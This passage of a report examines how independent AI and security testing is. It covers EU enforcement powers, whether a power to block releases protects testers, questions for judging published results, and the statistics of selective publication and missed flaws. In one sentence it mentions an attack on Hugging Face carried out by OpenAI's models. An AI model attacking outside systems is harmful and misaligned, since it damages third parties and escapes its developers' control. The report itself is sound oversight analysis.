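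Appeals also tend to come from developers. A developer whose model is blocked can easily show a judge an injury, but a hospital that thinks the regulator has approved a dangerous model may be unable to sue until the model harms it. A regulator that expects lawsuits only from developers has a reason to approve doubtful cases. Congress could counter this incentive by letting the regulator's testers put written disagreements on the public record.

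### How the European power works

The AI Act is the only one of these measures already in force. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act. It may also investigate risks that could affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from an official panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out these evaluations, and the developer must give them access.

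If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law calls these requests, but a developer that refuses one, or denies the evaluators access, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The developer can then challenge the fine in the European Union's courts.

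This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, but the Commission will usually be examining a model that people already use. Developers do not need its approval to release a model, and a formal evaluation may take months. Like Bowen with her voting machines, the Commission may then prefer imposing conditions to ordering a recall.

### Does the power to block protect testers?

The power to block a release greatly weakens a developer's threat to give testers less access after a harsh finding, because a developer that cannot sell its model until testing is complete gains nothing by keeping testers out. The finding is also harder to ignore, so testers need not soften it in the hope that the developer will act.

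The power also gives companies much more reason to dispute each finding. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round before the June order and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position will send lawyers, engineers and lobbyists to challenge any result that could stop its main product. Testers may then report only what they can prove beyond doubt. They might also record a borderline result as just under the threshold, where most of the falsified readings in Gujarat fell.

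Pressure can also come from the government. Officials who already want to restrict a company may look for a finding that justifies doing so, and those who have promised to help the industry may hope that the testers find nothing. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, as Nolan reported.

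Testers without power still face this pressure, and those who can neither stop a release nor publish a finding are the easiest to ignore. Hegseth cut the Pentagon testing director's office even though the director cannot veto a weapon. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing even though it had no power to block a model.

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a requirement to test before release works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. An approval system run on $10 million a year would soon have a backlog. Companies would complain to Congress about the delay, and the quickest way to reduce it would be to test less. A law that requires approval should therefore give the regulator a fixed budget, or charge developers a set fee that does not depend on the result.

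The power to block a model's release should probably go to an official who does not supervise the testers. Before the official decided, the testers would file a report on what they found, how certain they were and how the model compared with others on sale. The official would then weigh the danger against the harm a delay would cause and give reasons in writing. Neither the testers nor the official could then blame the other for their own mistakes.

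For urgent cases, the law could allow a hold of, say, ten working days while a second team repeated the test on the suspect model and its main competitors. The hold would lapse unless the official published a reason to extend it. In June 2026, that would have been enough time to check whether smaller models could produce the same code. Anthropic's engineers had begun checking this on the first evening.

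## Judging how independent a test was

Most people who read a test result cannot repeat the test, so they have to judge it from what the sponsor, the owner and the testers disclose. The word "independent" is little help. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) describes CAISSI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in the same sentence that mentions a request for its officials to report informally to the White House.

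How much independence matters also depends on the result. A working attack is convincing no matter who found it, because other people can try it. But if testers report no problems, the reader has to trust that they looked hard, looked in the right places and reported everything they found.

### Six questions for a published result

A reader should first write down which product, version, dates and kinds of attack the result covers. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to the version and uses the evaluator examined. The reader can then use the six questions to decide what to ask for.

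| Question | Documents to ask for | A good answer | An answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays and supervises? | The contract, and a list of the tester's other income from the owner | A body with no stake in the result pays a set amount and cannot withdraw it midway | The owner pays and may hire the tester again, or a supervisor can rewrite the draft |
| Who picks the testers? | The selection rules and the testers' declarations of interest | A third party chooses from several candidates | The owner chooses, or the tester also sells the owner advice |
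| Who sets the scope? | The dated test plan and the list of exclusions | The testers could widen the plan, and they recorded each change | The exclusions cover what a real attacker would try first |
| Who controls access? | The version tested, the dates of access and any requests the owner refused | The testers had the released version and enough time, and they explain any gaps | The owner could end access at will, or the report does not mention access |
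| Who may publish? | The publication clause and a list of all tests in the programme | The testers publish by a fixed date, and a reviewer may remove only secrets | The owner or sponsor can refuse, or only the owner has described the result |
| Who must act? | The name of the responsible official, the list of open flaws and the retest | A named person had a deadline, and someone else checked the repair | Nobody had to respond, or only the owner vouches for the repair |

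The contract is the best document to ask for first, because it often sets the terms for payment, access and publication. A sponsor that cannot release all of it can quote the relevant clauses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-deployment tests. If nobody will supply a document, the reader should record the answer as unknown, since there may be an innocent reason. But a clean result with several unknowns deserves little confidence.

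For an AI model, it also matters whether the developer could see the test questions. In a pilot by the auditing organisation AVERI, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The purpose of the test matters too. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that some evaluations imitate a typical user and others a skilled or malicious one. A model that behaves well with a typical user may still fail with a skilled or malicious one.

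A report that states its limits is usually more trustworthy than one that mentions none, though it can look weaker. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that they could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers can use these details to tell which conclusions to doubt.

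The six questions do not measure skill, and an independent tester can still do poor work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made the inspectors more accurate and consistent. A reader should therefore also look for the testers' previous work and ask whether anyone has checked it.

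### Where the standards for auditors disagree

Raji and colleagues compared audits in fields ranging from organic food to nursing homes. They concluded that an outside audit may be no better than a company's audit of itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, controls the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has to do little in response. More recent proposals for AI auditing raise most of the same concerns but recommend different remedies.

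**Payment.** Raji and colleagues want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay the auditor. Besides the Gujarat experiment, they cite studies of car inspections, in which drivers tended to stop using testing stations that failed their cars. Kalkar and colleagues would make AI companies pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign the evaluators.

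Brundage and colleagues accept that a company may pay for its less demanding audits, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. They would require another source of money for the more demanding ones, and they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading American developers and the Trump administration have instead endorsed letting companies choose and pay for their own evaluators, in a voluntary accord. Illinois will require auditors to be financially independent of the developer, but the developer will still commission the audit. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is more cautious still. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves companies free to decide when they need one.

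The evidence favours having someone other than the company choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues have a practical reason for moving more slowly, since few people have the necessary skills and many of those who do own shares in AI companies. But a third party could still assign the auditors who are available.

**Scope.** Raji and colleagues favour a precise question, such as whether an advertising system breaks a particular housing law, over a general search for bias. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release. A narrow question gives a clearer answer but makes it easier to miss something important.

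A test can be independent of vendors and still miss serious problems. NIST, a US government agency, regularly tested face recognition software and sold none of it, but before 2019 its tests did not measure differences between demographic groups. They therefore missed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. It can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not deliberate concealment or gaps between a company's documents and its practice. Many pre-deployment tests are probably at or near this level, so a clean result from one is weak evidence about the company as a whole.

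The proposals also treat refusals differently. Kalkar and colleagues would let an evaluator report that there was too little evidence to decide. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company had no adequate reason for refusing. The second rule gives the company a stronger incentive to cooperate, but someone impartial has to judge the reason.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work continuously inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees. Kalkar and colleagues see this growing practice as an early sign that the industry is capturing its evaluators. Raji and colleagues offer evidence for both views. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. But auditors also learn more about a company over time, and studies of compulsory rotation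 have had mixed results. A reader should check how long the testers have worked with the company and look for a second opinion if it has been many years.

**Publication.** Raji and colleagues propose a register of every audit result, at least in summary, because companies can bias reports they review before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publishing a shorter statement of the result and its limits.

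Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor confirmed that it was fair. This is the weakest of the four arrangements for the public, because a fair summary can omit the detail a customer needs. It would still improve on some current practice. In June 2026, for example, the public learned CAISI's opinion of Anthropic's safeguards only from Anthropic.

These proposals mainly concern outsiders examining companies, and Raji and colleagues often treat a public body as the solution. Brundage and colleagues also worry that one government could capture the body that supervises auditors, so they suggest letting several governments appoint its board. Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting such a body from political shifts. When a government runs the test, the reader has to apply these standards to the ministry as well as the company.

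Adan and colleagues offer a useful check of independence, which is whether the provider of an evaluator's resources can withdraw them at will. They point out that AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, instead assumes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing.

### Five tests compared

The table applies the six questions to five government-backed tests. "Good" means the arrangement protected the findings from interference or neglect, "poor" means it left them exposed, and "mixed" means it did some of each. The CAISI column covers its tests of American developers' models in late 2026.

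| | California, 2007 | Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Swiss public test, 2019 | CAMLIS, 2024 | CAISI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and supervision | **Good.** Vendors paid part of the cost but did not hire or supervise the testers | **Mixed.** The owner paid, but hackers earned more by finding more | **Mixed.** A firm hired by the authorities judged reports, but the owner received public money and paid the rewards | **Unknown.** NIST was a partner, but it is unclear who paid for what | **Mixed.** Developers do not fund the centre, but its staff reportedly answer informally to the White House |
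| Choice of testers | **Good.** The university assembled the teams | **Mixed.** Registration was open, but only to Americans | **Good.** Anyone in the world could join | **Good.** Testers qualified through an open contest | **Mixed.** The government supplies the testers; it is unknown whether developers can object |
| Scope | **Mixed.** The search was open-ended but left out county procedures | **Poor.** The owner admitted five public websites and no critical systems | **Poor.** The rules left out printers, cantonal computers and flaws shown only in the code | **Mixed.** Testers could criticise NIST's list of risks, but owners volunteered the products | **Mixed.** The tests suit security risks but leave out most social harms |
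| Access | **Mixed.** The law secured code and machines, but some arrived late | **Good.** Anyone could already reach the sites | **Mixed.** Testers had a close copy of the system, but for only four weeks | **Unknown.** Testers had working products, but it is unclear what else they received | **Poor.** Access is voluntary, and its length is unknown |
| Publication | **Mixed.** The state controlled release but published most findings quickly | **Unknown.** The department published totals; the pilot's terms for hackers are unclear | **Mixed.** Testers could publish, but the owner could make them wait | **Poor.** The report never came out, and it is unknown who decided that | **Poor.** Officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing |
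| Action | **Good.** Bowen had the power to act and a legal deadline | **Good.** A repair team was waiting | **Mixed.** The owner withdrew the system, but over flaws found outside the test | **Unknown.** No public account describes the repairs | **Poor.** The centre can advise developers but cannot give them orders |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading. The Swiss test did reasonably well on most questions, but its scope alone made the clean result unreliable. At CAMLIS, well-chosen testers found 139 ways round the systems' safeguards, but the public received no report. The Pentagon controlled most of its test, but this matters little for the 138 flaws it accepted, because a department has no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own websites. That control would matter more if the department cited the test as evidence that its other systems were safe.

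CAISI's ratings would be more independent for a Chinese model that it can download, because it would control its own access. It has continued to publish some of those results. Its tests of American models are harder to judge, partly because the centre also works with industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, which gives the centre another reason not to offend the companies it tests.

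The consequences of a bad result are also unclear. *US to evaluate upcoming models* noted that the administration had not disclosed what controls might follow a test. A bad result might affect government purchasing, since NIST's news page lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. CAISI could improve three of its ratings by disclosing how long it had each model, whether the developer had objected to any testers, and who had seen the draft report.

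### How selective publication distorts the record

Even if every published report is accurate, the reports can be misleading as a group. Suppose a government tests 1,000 systems (all figures in this example are invented).

1. Half of the systems, or 500, have a serious flaw.
2. The tests catch 80% of these flaws and raise no false alarms. They therefore find a flaw in 400 systems, or 40% of the total. The other 600 results look clean, although 100 of those systems have a flaw that the testers missed.
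3. Officials publish 25% of the bad results, which makes 100 reports, and 70% of the clean ones, which makes 420.
4. The public sees 520 reports, of which 100 (19%) show a flaw. The testers found flaws about twice as often as that.
5. The other 480 results stay private. They comprise 300 bad results and 180 clean ones. Of the 180 systems with clean results, 30 have a flaw that the testers missed. The chance of a flaw in a system with an unpublished test is therefore 330/480, or 69%.

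The next table changes only the share of bad results that officials publish.

| Bad results published | Published reports that show a flaw | Chance of a flaw if the test is unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 72% |
| 25% | 19% | 69% |
| 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 46% | 32% |

If officials publish 70% of bad results and 70% of clean ones, the published reports accurately reflect the overall results, and the lack of a report on a system isn't evidence either way. If they publish bad results more often than clean ones, the lack of a report is mildly reassuring. A government might do this with a foreign competitor's products, and the public would then think those products are worse than they are.

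In this example, selective publication does not make an individual clean report less reliable. A system with a published clean report has a 70/420, or 17%, chance of having a flaw, the same as for all clean results. A published clean report would be less reliable if officials also preferred to publish the least thorough tests.

Readers can draw a conclusion from a sponsor's silence about a model only if they know that a test took place and have some idea why the result is private. If a sponsor stops publishing results, as CAISI reportedly did for leading American models, readers can learn almost nothing about any one model from its silence. The solution is a public list of every test, with its date and the version tested, even when the findings stay secret. Such a list is compatible with the Canadian institute's approach, which UK AISI summarises as favouring openness about purpose and method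 while withholding dangerous details.

### Estimating what the testers missed

Testers sometimes report that they stopped because they found nothing more. If two teams have examined the same system separately, a reader can use the overlap in their findings to estimate how much they missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

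Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, and that 5 flaws appear on both lists. These figures are also invented. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20 flaws, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the system, its 15 flaws imply a total of 60:

N = (20 × 15) / 5 = 60

Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, about half the estimated total. A sponsor that announced these 30 findings and said the work was complete would be missing about 30 more.

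This estimate assumes that the teams worked separately, that every flaw was equally easy to find and that nobody repaired anything between the two tests. In security testing, the first two are often wrong, which usually makes the estimate too low.

If both teams work within the same scope, both will miss the flaws outside it. Suppose the system has 120 flaws, but the rules let the teams examine only the half that contains 60 of them. The teams could still find 20 and 15 flaws with 5 in common, and the estimate would still be 60, which leaves out the 60 flaws in the excluded half. Similarly, comparing more participants' reports from the Swiss test would not have revealed the flaws that its rules placed out of scope.

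Two teams that use the same scanning software, or try the same well-known attacks on an AI model, will tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap between their lists. If the lists had 10 flaws in common instead of 5, the estimated total would fall to (20 × 15) / 10 = 30. The teams would have found 25 different flaws, so only 5 would seem to remain, even if their shared methods had missed many difficult ones.

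The estimate can also be too high if the sponsor gives each team a different part of the system, because the teams will then find few of the same flaws however thorough they are. It is also unstable when the overlap is small. With 4 flaws in common the estimate is 75, and with 6 it is 50. The estimate is therefore a rough guide, and probably a minimum when the teams had the same rules and similar methods.

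Sponsors rarely publish what readers need for this calculation. The Pentagon's fact sheet did not separate duplicate reports from invalid ones. Ohio's researchers had read California's published reports before they started, so their list of flaws was not independent of California's. A sponsor that wants a usable estimate should keep the teams apart until both have finished, let them choose their own methods, and publish how many flaws each team found and how many both found.
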